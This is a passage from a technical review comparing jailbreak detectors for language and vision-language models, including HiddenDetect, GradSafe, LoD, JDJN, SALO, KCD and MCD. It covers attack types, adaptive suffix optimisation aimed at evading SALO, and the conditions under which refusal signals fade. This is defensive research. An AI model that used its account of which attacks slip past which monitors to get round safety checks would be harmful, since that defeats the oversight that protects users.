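| Attack | LLaVA, SEED-Bench | LLaVA, MM-Vet v2 | Qwen2.5-VL, SEED-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL, MM-Vet v2 | CogVLM, SEED-Bench | CogVLM, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.453 | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.576 | 0.913 | 0.694 |
| JOOD | 0.958 | 0.909 | 0.851 | 0.941 | 0.886 | 0.756 |
| HADES | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.967 | 0.964 | 0.894 |
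| VAJM | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.744 | 0.864 | 0.977 | 0.885 |
| UMK | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.968 | 0.870 |
| Average | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.676 | 0.816 | 0.941 | 0.820 |

Switching the harmless prompts from SEED-Bench to MM-Vet v2 lowered HiddenDetect's AUROC for every attack on LLaVA and CogVLM and raised it for every attack on Qwen2.5-VL. The average changed by −0.06 on LLaVA, −0.12 on CogVLM and +0.14 on Qwen2.5-VL. With SEED-Bench, HiddenDetect seems to work far better on CogVLM than on Qwen2.5-VL, but with MM-Vet v2 the two are almost equal. A difference of 0.1 between AUROCs from different papers may therefore be due more to the choice of harmless prompts than to the detector.

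The answer format may be one reason. SEED-Bench is multiple-choice, while MM-Vet v2 has open-ended questions, and this difference could change which words the later layers favour. This is conjecture, since Liang and colleagues don't examine HiddenDetect's scores on the two sets.

The choice of layers may make the detector more sensitive to such differences. Liang and colleagues used layers 16 to 29 for LLaVA, as in the original paper, but only layer 24 for Qwen2.5-VL and only layer 26 for CogVLM. With a single layer, irregularities in that layer's scores are not averaged out across others. The trapezoidal rule would also give every prompt a score of zero when applied to one layer, so they must have calculated the final score another way for these two models.

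Their LLaVA results contrast with the weak ones Nian and colleagues got when they re-ran HiddenDetect on the same 7B model. HiddenDetect scored 0.970 at distinguishing VAJM attacks, which used harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, from MM-Vet v2 prompts, so other researchers can get strong results from the method on this model. This doesn't confirm the original 0.997, though, because an attack that changes only pixels may leave the harmful request in plain text, where it is easier to detect.

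### A detector trained without attacks

Liang and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate their own detector, LoD, which also reads the model's layers but learns the signs of an unsafe request from examples instead of using a word list.

A linear classifier at each layer converts the hidden state $e^l$ into a probability that the input is unsafe:

$$C_l(e^l) = \text{sigmoid}(w_l^\top e^l + b_l)$$

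Liang and colleagues train these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, none of which contain a jailbreak. They keep the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate and list its probabilities for each prompt. A small network called an autoencoder then learns to compress and reconstruct the lists for 320 safe prompts. It reconstructs similar lists well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a prompt as an attack.

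LoD averaged 0.9999 on all three models with SEED-Bench as the harmless set, and between 0.968 and 0.982 with MM-Vet v2. HiddenDetect's best average in the same tests was 0.941.

Even LoD scored the two harmless sets quite differently. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was 0.0095 for SEED-Bench and 0.107 for MM-Vet v2, about 11 times as high. The attacks averaged between 0.48 and 0.90, so most could still be told apart from the harmless prompts. An autoencoder trained on safe prompts flags whatever is unlike them, a weakness Hua and colleagues found in JailDAM. Testing on two harmless sets doesn't establish how LoD would handle medical scans or screenshots.

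Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal directly by feeding HiddenDetect's features to the same autoencoder. With those features, the average AUROC ranged from 0.629 to 0.813 across the models. They concluded that their learned probabilities work better as features.

The comparison puts HiddenDetect at a disadvantage because the autoencoder worsened its results on both models. Without it, HiddenDetect's ordinary total scored 0.867 on LLaVA and 0.941 on CogVLM. The autoencoder flags unusually low scores as readily as unusually high ones, although only high scores indicate refusal. Training a simple classifier on HiddenDetect's layer scores with the same 100 pairs would be a better test.

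### How many attacks it catches at a strict threshold

Liang and colleagues also measured the share of attacks that HiddenDetect catches when it may flag only 1% of the SEED-Bench prompts.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JOOD | 58.0% | 8.3% | 40.3% |
| HADES | 95.3% | 20.5% | 77.0% |
| VAJM | 80.2% | 14.8% | 69.5% |
| UMK | 12.0% | 0.0% | 62.8% |
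| Average | 49.1% | 8.7% | 49.9% |

These results are much less encouraging than the AUROCs. MML on CogVLM has an AUROC of 0.913, but at this threshold the detector misses every attack. MML attacks outscore most harmless prompts, but a few harmless prompts score higher than all of the attacks. UMK on LLaVA has a similar problem, with an AUROC of 0.931 and a detection rate of 12%.

GradSafe caught 56.8% of attacks on LLaVA, 84.6% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.1% on CogVLM under the same limit. It caught more attacks than HiddenDetect on two of the three models, although HiddenDetect had the higher average AUROC on one of those two.

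In another test, Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to allow it to flag 10% of about 200 harmless questions from a separate benchmark, MOAT. HiddenDetect's average F1 was 0.695 on LLaVA, 0.451 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.631 on CogVLM. It still caught no MML attacks on any model. On CogVLM, every MML attack therefore scored below the top tenth of the MOAT questions, even though most outscored the SEED-Bench questions.

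### Testing only attacks that succeed

Gan and colleagues set a harder test by including only attacks that had made the target model comply. Leaving out attacks that the model would have refused anyway can change the results considerably. For example, if a model refuses half of all attacks, a detector that catches 90% of the refused attacks and 30% of the successful ones would score 60% overall but only 30% on a test like this.

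The tests used LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Janus-Pro-7B, with MM-Vet as the harmless set. The attacks came from JailBreakV-28K, FigStep and JAMLLM, which optimises the pixels of an image. The table gives the share of attacks caught with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The last two rows show the paper's own detector, JDJN, after training on two different sets of attacks.

| Detector | LLaVA, JailBreakV | LLaVA, FigStep | LLaVA, JAMLLM | Janus-Pro, JailBreakV | Janus-Pro, FigStep | Janus-Pro, JAMLLM |
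|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 33.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| GradSafe | 86.2% | 74.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 45.4% |
| JDJN, trained on JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| JDJN, trained on FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

HiddenDetect misses about two thirds of the successful JailBreakV attacks on LLaVA and nearly half of the FigStep attacks. GradSafe does better in five of the six columns.

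The FigStep result doesn't show whether the original AUROC of 0.846 or the re-run's 0.577 is more accurate, because a detector that catches 55.2% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate could have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.98. The FigStep test also used an older version of LLaVA than the other two tests.

JDJN looks for "JailNeurons", the individual numbers in a layer's output that help a jailbreak succeed. Gan and colleagues take a successful attack and multiply each number in the output by $1-m$, where $m$ lies between 0 and 1. They then adjust the values of $m$ to minimise

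$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + \text{loss}(\text{“sorry”})$$

One term of the objective is small when the model is likely to reply with "sorry". The other sums the values of $m$, which keeps most of them near zero. The procedure therefore finds a small set of neurons whose suppression turns compliance into refusal. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this set makes up less than 2% of each model's neurons. A linear classifier then learns to detect attacks from the activations of these neurons in every fifth layer of LLaVA or every third layer of Janus-Pro.

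Suppressing the selected neurons in one layer raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to at least 0.2 for successful JailBreakV attacks. Suppressing five times as many random neurons raised it to at most 0.005. This is good evidence that the selected neurons affect whether the jailbreak works.

The comparison with HiddenDetect favours JDJN, because JDJN trains on attacks and uses MM-Vet for both training and testing. JailBreakV also contains FigStep-style attacks, so FigStep is not really an unseen attack for the version trained on JailBreakV. The version trained on FigStep is a fairer test of JDJN on unfamiliar attacks. It detects 52.4% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA, compared with 34.0% for HiddenDetect, and 77.6% on Janus-Pro, compared with 61.1%. Its advantage on JailBreakV is larger, around 40 percentage points on both models.

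Gan and colleagues also tried "unfortunately" instead of "sorry" as the target word when they searched for neurons, and accuracy on harmless text prompts fell from 95.6% to 72.2%. They suggest that "sorry" works better because models use it more often when they refuse. HiddenDetect gives both words equal weight in its list of 20 tokens, so unequal weights may be worth testing.

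## Attacks that leave a weak refusal signal

HiddenDetect can catch an attack only if the model represents the request as harmful and this shows up as refusal-related words at the last position, within the layer band. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the method relies on unsafe prompts consistently producing distinct activation patterns, and they expect that some attacks won't produce them.

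A harmful request can have three outcomes inside the model.

| Case | Does the model register the harm? | Reply | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Yes | Refusal | Usually strong |
| Overridden | Yes | Compliance | Present, but often weaker |
| Unrecognised | No | Compliance | None |

A detector is most useful in the overridden case. If the harm goes unrecognised, no choice of words, layers or threshold will help.

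### How often the harm goes unrecognised

Zhao and colleagues provide a rough estimate for text-only models. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. If it was closer to the harmful average across the layers, they counted the harm as registered. The table shows how often this happened for successful jailbreaks.

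| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Most of the suffix attacks fall into the overridden case, while a quarter to more than half of the persuasive prompts seem to go unrecognised. These shares depend on the cutoff between the two groups, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint they used may not be the right one.

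Training can also make a model comply despite an internal signal that a request is harmful. After fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions, one model began to accept new harmful instructions, but its harmfulness scores for them hardly changed.

*HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. If they are nearly at right angles, an attack can suppress one without affecting the other. The layers HiddenDetect uses for LLaVA are in the second half of the model, so the harm words in its list may matter most for these attacks.

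The evidence for vision-language models is less direct. On average, the layer classifiers that Liang and colleagues trained for LoD scored attacks between safe prompts and plainly unsafe ones, which fits the overridden case. But the scores of individual attacks and safe prompts overlapped considerably at each layer.

The MML attack encrypts its requests, and HiddenDetect usually scored them below harmless prompts on LLaVA. They may be an example of the unrecognised case, since the model may not have decoded the request by the end of the prompt. However, GradSafe scored at least 0.98 on MML with all three models, so these prompts do affect the model's computation distinctively. GradSafe may be detecting the harm or just the unusual format.

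### Later and weaker peaks

Jiang and colleagues examined how layer scores change when a harmful request becomes less direct. They compared direct requests with jailbreaks, each with and without generated images.

Direct requests had higher scores throughout the model, with or without an image. The jailbreaks had lower scores that peaked later, and those with generated images peaked latest. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

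This last finding is a correlation that Jiang and colleagues read from curves. They report no correlation coefficient, and they didn't move the peak to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A confusing prompt might both delay the refusal signal and make the model more likely to comply, without the delay causing the compliance.

The paper's explanation for the delay is that the model has to combine the image and the text into one request before it can react to the harm. If images alone caused the delay, the signal should also peak later for direct requests with images than for direct requests without them, but the paper doesn't report this. Indirect wording may therefore be part of the cause.

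These curves are another reason to treat the paper's puzzling remark about harmless queries at layers 22 to 24 as a slip.

A lower peak and a later peak affect the detection score differently. Suppose the layer scores rise by 0.005 per layer to a peak of 0.020, then fall at the same rate. The table shows the trapezoidal total over LLaVA's band, layers 16 to 29, when the peak moves or every score halves.

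| Position of peak | Height of peak | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Layer 28 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Layer 24 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Layer 28 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Delaying the signal by four layers lowers the score by 28%, while halving the signal lowers it by 50%. Delay has a larger effect when the band is narrow. Hua and colleagues used layers 22 to 26 for Qwen2.5-VL, and with that band, moving the peak from layer 24 to layer 27 without changing its height would cut the score from 0.060 to 0.023.

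Extending the band to the final layer would recover some of a delayed signal, but the band rule excludes that layer by design. Small differences in setup also matter more when the signal is weak, which might explain part of the gap between the two FigStep results on LLaVA.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B and found that it nearly vanished in the late layers for some visually disguised requests. This direction is different from HiddenDetect's word-based vector, which the paper did not measure.

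### Tracing refusal to earlier positions

The refusal signal may be weak at the last position even when it is stronger earlier in the prompt. Hu and colleagues looked for this stronger signal in text-only models using causal tracing, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see what changes.

They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" They ran the harmful prompt and saved its hidden states. They then ran the harmless prompt, replaced its hidden states at one position in three consecutive layers with the saved ones, and checked whether the model now refused.

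The two prompts have identical hidden states before the key word, so copying them had no effect. Copying the states at "bomb" caused refusals from the early layers onwards. At the next token, the question mark, copying had little effect in the early layers but a strong one in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following positions and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues found the same general pattern across 40 pairs of prompts.

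They also compared the token after the harmful word with the last token, using 160 pairs. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying the token after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token. When they copied six tokens at a time, the end of the prompt did slightly better, but the prompts were so short that the last six tokens also included those just after the harmful word.

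These results show where changing the hidden states can cause a refusal, but a detector may work best at a different position. A change at an early position can spread to every later position through attention, while a change at the last position affects only that position until the reply begins. The last position could therefore have less causal effect on refusal and still contain a signal that a detector can use.

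Causal attention gives a stronger reason to check earlier positions for a refusal signal. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so a suffix added after a harmful request can suppress refusal at the end of the prompt but cannot change the hidden states at the positions before the suffix.

This guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword the request itself. It also offers less protection in a vision-language model if the image comes before the question, because an optimised image can then influence every position in the question.

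### SALO: a trained detector for the whole prompt

Hu and colleagues used these findings to build SALO, a detector for text-only models. It takes the hidden states at every prompt position from a range of middle layers, such as layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and arranges them in a grid by layer and position.

Small filters scan this grid for patterns that span three layers and two, three or five tokens. SALO keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, and a final linear layer combines these into a score. Keeping the maximum matters because the signal occupies only a few positions. When Hu and colleagues used the average instead, detection of AutoDAN, a natural-language jailbreak, fell from 100% to 0% on Llama.

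SALO has up to 20 million parameters of its own and, unlike HiddenDetect, needs training. It was trained on about 5,500 prompts from two safety datasets, with those marked as jailbreaks removed, so it had to recognise attacks from what it had learned about ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and used the same threshold for every attack. Those prompts are written to resemble harmful ones, so the researchers expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary requests, but they didn't measure this. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that SALO flagged under attacks including GCG, which adds an optimised suffix to the prompt, and prefilling, which forces the reply to start with agreement.

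| Model | Plain harmful requests | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | AUROC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% | 0.946 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% | 0.948 |

These rates include attacks that failed. Without a detector, only 11.7% of the GCG attacks on Llama succeeded. SALO missed 14.6% of all GCG attacks on Llama, which could include every successful one. The Mistral result is more convincing. Without a detector, 55.4% of the GCG attacks on Mistral succeeded, and SALO missed only 3.5% of all GCG attacks on it, so SALO must have caught at least 93% of the successful ones.

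Hu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detector. They optimised suffixes for 70 harmful prompts to both elicit a harmful reply and lower SALO's score. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but the share of prompts that produced harmful replies also fell, from 25.7% to 7%. Many of the suffixes that evaded SALO distorted the request too much for the model to interpret it correctly.

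Only one prompt both avoided detection and got the model to comply. It asked for a review of a product that the writer had never used, which the model may not have treated as harmful. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, with 50 optimisation steps and one setting for the balance between the two goals. An attacker who ran more steps or tried other settings might do better.

### What this means for reading only the last position

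Hu and colleagues argue that detectors relying on the last position are inherently insufficient. To test this, they built a simple detector that projects the last position's hidden states onto a refusal direction, using the same training data and layers as SALO. It caught none of the GCG attacks on Qwen and 0.4% of those on Llama.

However, this detector also caught only 50.4% of plain harmful requests on Qwen and 13.3% on Llama, even though both models refused more than 96% of those requests on their own. Suppression by an attack can't explain these misses. The XSTest threshold was probably too strict for this detector, so the comparison exaggerates the weakness of the last position. The detector's AUROC on XSTest was 0.930 on Qwen and 0.902 on Llama, not far below SALO's.

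The comparison also doesn't show how HiddenDetect would perform. Hu and colleagues cite it but didn't test it, and its word list may give different results from a refusal direction. Their work does support the claim that a low score at the last position is only weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

A developer could extend HiddenDetect by computing its layer scores at every position and keeping the highest total. However, the word list may not work well in the middle of a prompt, where the logit lens shows which words might come next in the user's message, because "sorry" or "illegal" is seldom a natural continuation. The developer would have to choose the layer band again, and possibly the words. Taking the maximum over hundreds of positions would also raise the scores of harmless prompts, so the developer would need to raise the threshold too.

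Reading more of the prompt can't help if the model never recognizes the harm. Hu and colleagues give the example of encoded requests that the model fails to decode, and suggest decoding the input first or adding an external filter. If the model decodes the request only while writing its reply, the signal may appear after HiddenDetect has finished. *HARC* extends the harmfulness and refusal directions to positions in the reply, on the hypothesis that the model may still recognize harm there after an attack has bypassed refusal in the prompt. HiddenDetect could repeat its check during the reply, but by then the model might already have produced some of the harmful text.

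## False alarms on harmless text and images

An operator can catch more attacks with a weak refusal signal by lowering the threshold, but the detector then flags more harmless inputs. On LLaVA, Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.327 for HiddenDetect on MML, the attack that encrypts its requests. If the detector catches half of these attacks at a false-positive rate of $f$, its true-positive rate is at least 0.5 at every higher false-positive rate, so the AUROC is at least $0.5(1-f)$. An AUROC of 0.327 therefore requires $f$ to be at least 0.346, which means that catching half of the MML attacks would also flag more than a third of the harmless inputs.

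### What makes a harmless input score high

HiddenDetect raises a false alarm when a harmless prompt leads the model to rank the 20 listed words highly within the layer band. Many of those words name harm or danger, so a sinister topic may be enough to trigger a false alarm.

| Harmless input | Listed words it could favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A safe question with alarming words | illegal, deadly, criminal | Measured with XSTest |
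| A picture of a weapon or a wound | dangerous, deadly, harmful | Inferred from the list |
| A warning sign | warning, caution, dangerous | Inferred from the list |
| A headline or book cover about crime | criminal, illegal, conspiracy | Inferred from the list |
| A photo too blurred to answer the question | sorry, unfortunately | Inferred from the list |

XSTest's safe questions use alarming words in harmless ways, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process. With LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC of 0.868 on this set means that a safe question outscored an unsafe one in about 13% of pairs. With Qwen-VL, this happened in about 24%. The detector did better on FigTxt, whose harmless questions are not designed to sound dangerous. Alarming words may raise the scores of XSTest's safe questions, but the two sets also have different harmful prompts. Comparing XSTest's safe questions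 with neutral ones would isolate the effect of the wording.

For images, the closest evidence measures refusal rates rather than detection scores. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) paired safe questions with harmful images and counted how often ten models refused. Nine refused less than 26% of the time. When the image contained written text instead, refusal rates rose to between 10% and 60%, which the paper attributes to the models reading the text. Text in images may therefore cause more false alarms than pictures of weapons or wounds.

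A model can recognise a weapon in a harmless prompt, rank "deadly" highly in its middle layers and still answer the question. HiddenDetect could flag such a prompt even though the model was never close to refusing it, so the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts may understate HiddenDetect's false alarm rate.

A warning sign could raise the score more directly. If a user asks what the sign says, the answer may include "warning" or "caution", and the logit lens shows which words the model favours next. With 20 refusal tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the layer score divides each refusal token's logit by the typical logit size, adds the results, and divides the sum by $\sqrt{20 \times 32{,}000} = 800$. A single token with a logit ten times the typical size therefore adds about 0.0125, which is almost the whole gap between the peak scores of the malicious and benign queries in Jiang and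 colleagues' illustration.

Capital letters may limit this effect. The list contains "warning" but not "Warning", and a reply is more likely to start with the capitalised form, so the lower-case form would also have to rank highly for the effect to occur.

A model may also apologize for reasons unrelated to safety. If it can't read a blurred label, it may begin its reply with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and both words are on HiddenDetect's list in at least one form. HiddenDetect has no way to tell this kind of refusal from one made for safety. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies such refusals separately, using MoHoBench, a set of questions that the image can't answer because they are vague, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or depend on missing context.

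Even a blank image may contribute to false alarms. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) tested models on harmless text prompts with and without a blank image. Adding the image considerably raised refusals on harmless prompts that sounded toxic, but not on neutral ones. If the refusal signal in the hidden states follows the same pattern, a safe question with alarming words could score higher just because the user attached a picture.

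Jiang and colleagues' image tests can't show how often harmless pictures of weapons, injuries or hazard signs, or unreadable photographs, cause false alarms. Their harmless images all come from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary visual questions that wasn't built to include such pictures.

### Trained probes that rely on trigger words

Alarming words also mislead detectors that learn from hidden states. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate malicious from benign text prompts using the hidden states of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They mainly used the hidden state at the last position of the final layer.

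The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources as their training data, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, so high accuracy there didn't require an understanding of harm.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep their structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded them to remove the typical instruction format, the probes flagged at most about 17%. Most of the false alarms seem to have come from wording typical of harmful instructions.

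To test the effect of alarming vocabulary separately, the researchers ran the probes on XSTest's safe questions, which contain such words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The researchers conclude that probes learn instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

The finding about instruction patterns probably doesn't carry over fully to HiddenDetect. Its word list has no weights fitted to a dataset, so it can't learn that a phrase such as "how to make" usually comes from a harmful source. FigTxt provides a check, because half of its harmless prompts copy the step-by-step format of the attacks. The overall AUROC is the average for the two halves. With LLaVA it was 0.976, so even if the detector was perfect on the direct questions, its AUROC on the step-by-step ones was at least

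$$2 \times 0.976 - 1 = 0.952$$

The same calculation gives at least 0.924 for CogVLM but only 0.732 for Qwen-VL, so format could still affect the result for Qwen-VL. Format could also have a small effect through the twelve example prompts that determine the layer band.

Trigger words are more likely to remain a problem. HiddenDetect's list itself includes words about crime and danger, and the model may favour them whenever a prompt mentions those subjects. The model may also have learned to refuse harmless prompts that contain such words, in which case HiddenDetect would flag them too. The size of the problem is unknown because the probes' false-positive rates can't be compared with an AUROC. Running HiddenDetect on the bomb-to-bread prompts and on XSTest at one fixed threshold would measure both effects.

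### A benchmark that mixes text and images

Hua and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on a mixture of harmless and harmful inputs from several sources. This is a harder test than most, because a single threshold has to work for text-only prompts, attack images and ordinary photographs.

| | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 250 from XSTest, 300 from FigTxt | 450 from VizWiz |
| Harmful | 200 from XSTest, 350 from FigTxt | 200 with optimised images, 150 FigStep attacks from JailBreakV-28K |

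VizWiz pairs photographs taken by blind people with questions about the images. Many of the images are blurred or badly framed, so the set is closer to everyday use than MM-Vet.

Hua and colleagues say the benchmark has equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs, but these figures add up to 1,000 harmless and 900 harmful. The table below gives their results for HiddenDetect and the accuracy that the two rates would give if the groups were the same size.

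| Model | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Reported accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.759 | 68.7% | 57.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% |

The detector flagged about one in six harmless inputs on LLaVA. On InternVL3, it flagged more than half, and it was only slightly more likely to flag a harmful input than a harmless one.

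The reported accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 don't follow from the reported rates. Using 1,000 harmless and 900 harmful inputs makes the mismatch slightly worse. The accuracies would require about 61% of the inputs to be harmful for Qwen2.5-VL and 76% for InternVL3, but both models were tested on the same benchmark. If the rates are right, InternVL3's F1 is about 61%, and the reported 54.6% is actually its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. The rates for these two models may therefore be unreliable.

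HiddenDetect still compared well with other training-free detectors. GradSafe flagged 64.9% of harmless inputs on LLaVA, 44.7% on Qwen2.5-VL and 54.7% on InternVL3. JailGuard flagged 35.3%, 51.9% and 21.6% on the same models, in that order. HiddenDetect had the highest AUROC of the three detectors on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL but the lowest on InternVL3.

#### How much the threshold could explain

Hua and colleagues describe in their appendix how they set up GradSafe, JailGuard and JailDAM, but not HiddenDetect. They don't say how they chose HiddenDetect's threshold or whether they rebuilt its word list for the newer models.

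The threshold for InternVL3 was probably a poor one. Suppose the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates at any threshold is $J$. The curve then never rises more than $J$ above the diagonal, which limits the area under it:

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-J)^2}{2}$$

With an AUROC of 0.759, $J$ must be at least 0.306, so some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 65%. The reported rates give only 55.8%. A better threshold would reduce the number of errors, but it wouldn't improve the ranking of the prompts, so the AUROC would still be low.

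#### False alarms on images alone

Hua and colleagues don't break HiddenDetect's results down by source, so its false-positive rate on images alone is unreported. On LLaVA, the overall rate of 16.8% amounts to 168 false alarms. The rate for the VizWiz photographs could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all the false alarms came from text prompts, to 37%, if they all came from photographs. For Qwen2.5-VL, the range is 0% to 83%.

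With InternVL3, the detector raised 571 false alarms, which is more than the total number of either text prompts (550) or photographs (450). It must therefore have flagged at least 121 text prompts (22%) and at least 21 photographs (about 5%).

JailGuard treats inconsistent replies as a sign of an attack, which led to false alarms on VizWiz. In one harmless example, the user asked for the text in a blurred image, and the model gave a different reading each time. HiddenDetect doesn't compare replies, so it avoids this error, but the same image might still cause a false alarm by making the model more likely to apologise.

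### Two detectors trained on labelled examples

Hua and colleagues also used the benchmark to test their own detectors, KCD and MCD. Both compare a new prompt with known harmless and harmful prompts, so they don't flag a photograph as an attack just because it is unfamiliar.

A small network compresses the hidden state at the last position of one layer, from 4,096 numbers to 256 for LLaVA. The network is trained to keep prompts from the same dataset close together and to move the centre of the harmless group away from the centre of the harmful group.

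KCD (K-nearest Contrastive Detection) then finds the 50th nearest harmless example and the 50th nearest harmful example, and subtracts one distance from the other:

$$s_{\text{KCD}} = \lVert z - z_{(50)}^{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert z - z_{(50)}^{\text{harmful}} \rVert$$

Here $z$ is the shortened hidden state, scaled to length 1. A prompt that is 0.9 away from the harmless examples and 0.4 away from the harmful ones scores 0.5, and the positive value means that it lies closer to the harmful examples. An odd photograph that is 1.2 away from both groups scores zero, but a detector that measured only the distance to harmless examples would probably flag it.

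MCD (Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection) uses the same idea with a different distance. It describes each training dataset by its average and its spread. It then takes the input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless dataset and subtracts its distance to the nearest harmful one.

The training data had 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. It didn't include the type of JailBreakV-28K attack used in the test, or anything from the other test sources. The table shows the range of average results over the three layers that Hua and colleagues selected for each model.

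| Model | Measure | HiddenDetect | KCD | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Attacks caught | 79.9% | 94.1–95.3% | 95.5–97.2% |
| | False alarms | 16.8% | 10.1–16.6% | 15.2–20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attacks caught | 85.4% | 96.1–97.2% | 94.9–98.2% |
| | False alarms | 37.3% | 17.8–22.5% | 24.2–25.2% |
| InternVL3 | Attacks caught | 68.7% | 97.0–97.6% | 95.2–97.5% |
| | False alarms | 57.1% | 15.5–21.6% | 17.0–20.1% |

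On LLaVA, HiddenDetect raised about as many false alarms as the trained detectors and more than KCD's best layer. It fell behind there mainly by missing about 20% of the attacks, while KCD and MCD missed 3% to 6%. On the other two models, it did worse on both false alarms and missed attacks.

The trained detectors had the benefit of 2,000 labelled examples and a threshold tuned on part of their training data. Their false-positive rates typically varied by 3 to 7 percentage points between training runs because the small network had little training data.

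Much of KCD's advantage on LLaVA comes from the labelled examples rather than the network. Without the network, KCD had an AUROC of 0.961 at layer 16, still well above HiddenDetect's 0.901. The network mattered more on InternVL3, where removing it lowered KCD's AUROC from 0.930 to 0.846 at layer 20, and MCD's accuracy fell to about 51%, roughly chance.

KCD and MCD can both fail on attacks unlike their training examples. In a test with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, MCD's accuracy was 11.2% before it had any examples of such attacks, and five to ten examples improved it greatly. A developer who chooses KCD or MCD over HiddenDetect should expect to collect new examples as attacks change.

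### Most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

About half of the benchmark's inputs are harmful, but most real requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 requests, or 1%, are harmful. At the rates measured on LLaVA, HiddenDetect would catch 799 of them and flag 16,632 of the 99,000 harmless requests. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\frac{799}{799 + 16{,}632} = 4.6\%$$

| Detector and model | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
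|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA | 799 | 16,632 | 4.6% |
| HiddenDetect, Qwen2.5-VL | 854 | 36,927 | 2.3% |
| HiddenDetect, InternVL3 | 687 | 56,529 | 1.2% |
| KCD, LLaVA layer 16 | 941 | 9,999 | 8.6% |
| MCD, LLaVA layer 16 | 972 | 15,048 | 6.1% |

If requests were flagged at random, 1% of the flags would be correct, so the detector does barely better than chance on InternVL3. The trained detectors do better, but more than 90% of their flags would also be wrong.

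If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 0.5% of HiddenDetect's flags on LLaVA are correct. If 1% of requests are harmful, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8% while still catching 79.9% of attacks for half of its flags to be correct. This may not be possible, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer attacks. In the tests by Liang and colleagues that allowed false alarms on 1% of SEED-Bench questions, HiddenDetect caught an average of 49.1% of attacks on LLaVA. At those rates, about a third of its flags would be correct if 1% of requests were harmful.

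AUROCs close to 0.99 don't show that a detector would still catch most attacks with a false-positive rate below 1%, although Hua and colleagues argue this about their own detectors. MCD's AUROC of 0.986 leaves an area of 0.014 above the curve, and catching no attacks until the false-positive rate reached 1% would use up only 0.01 of that area. The detectors may well work at a strict threshold, but the true-positive rate there has to be measured separately.

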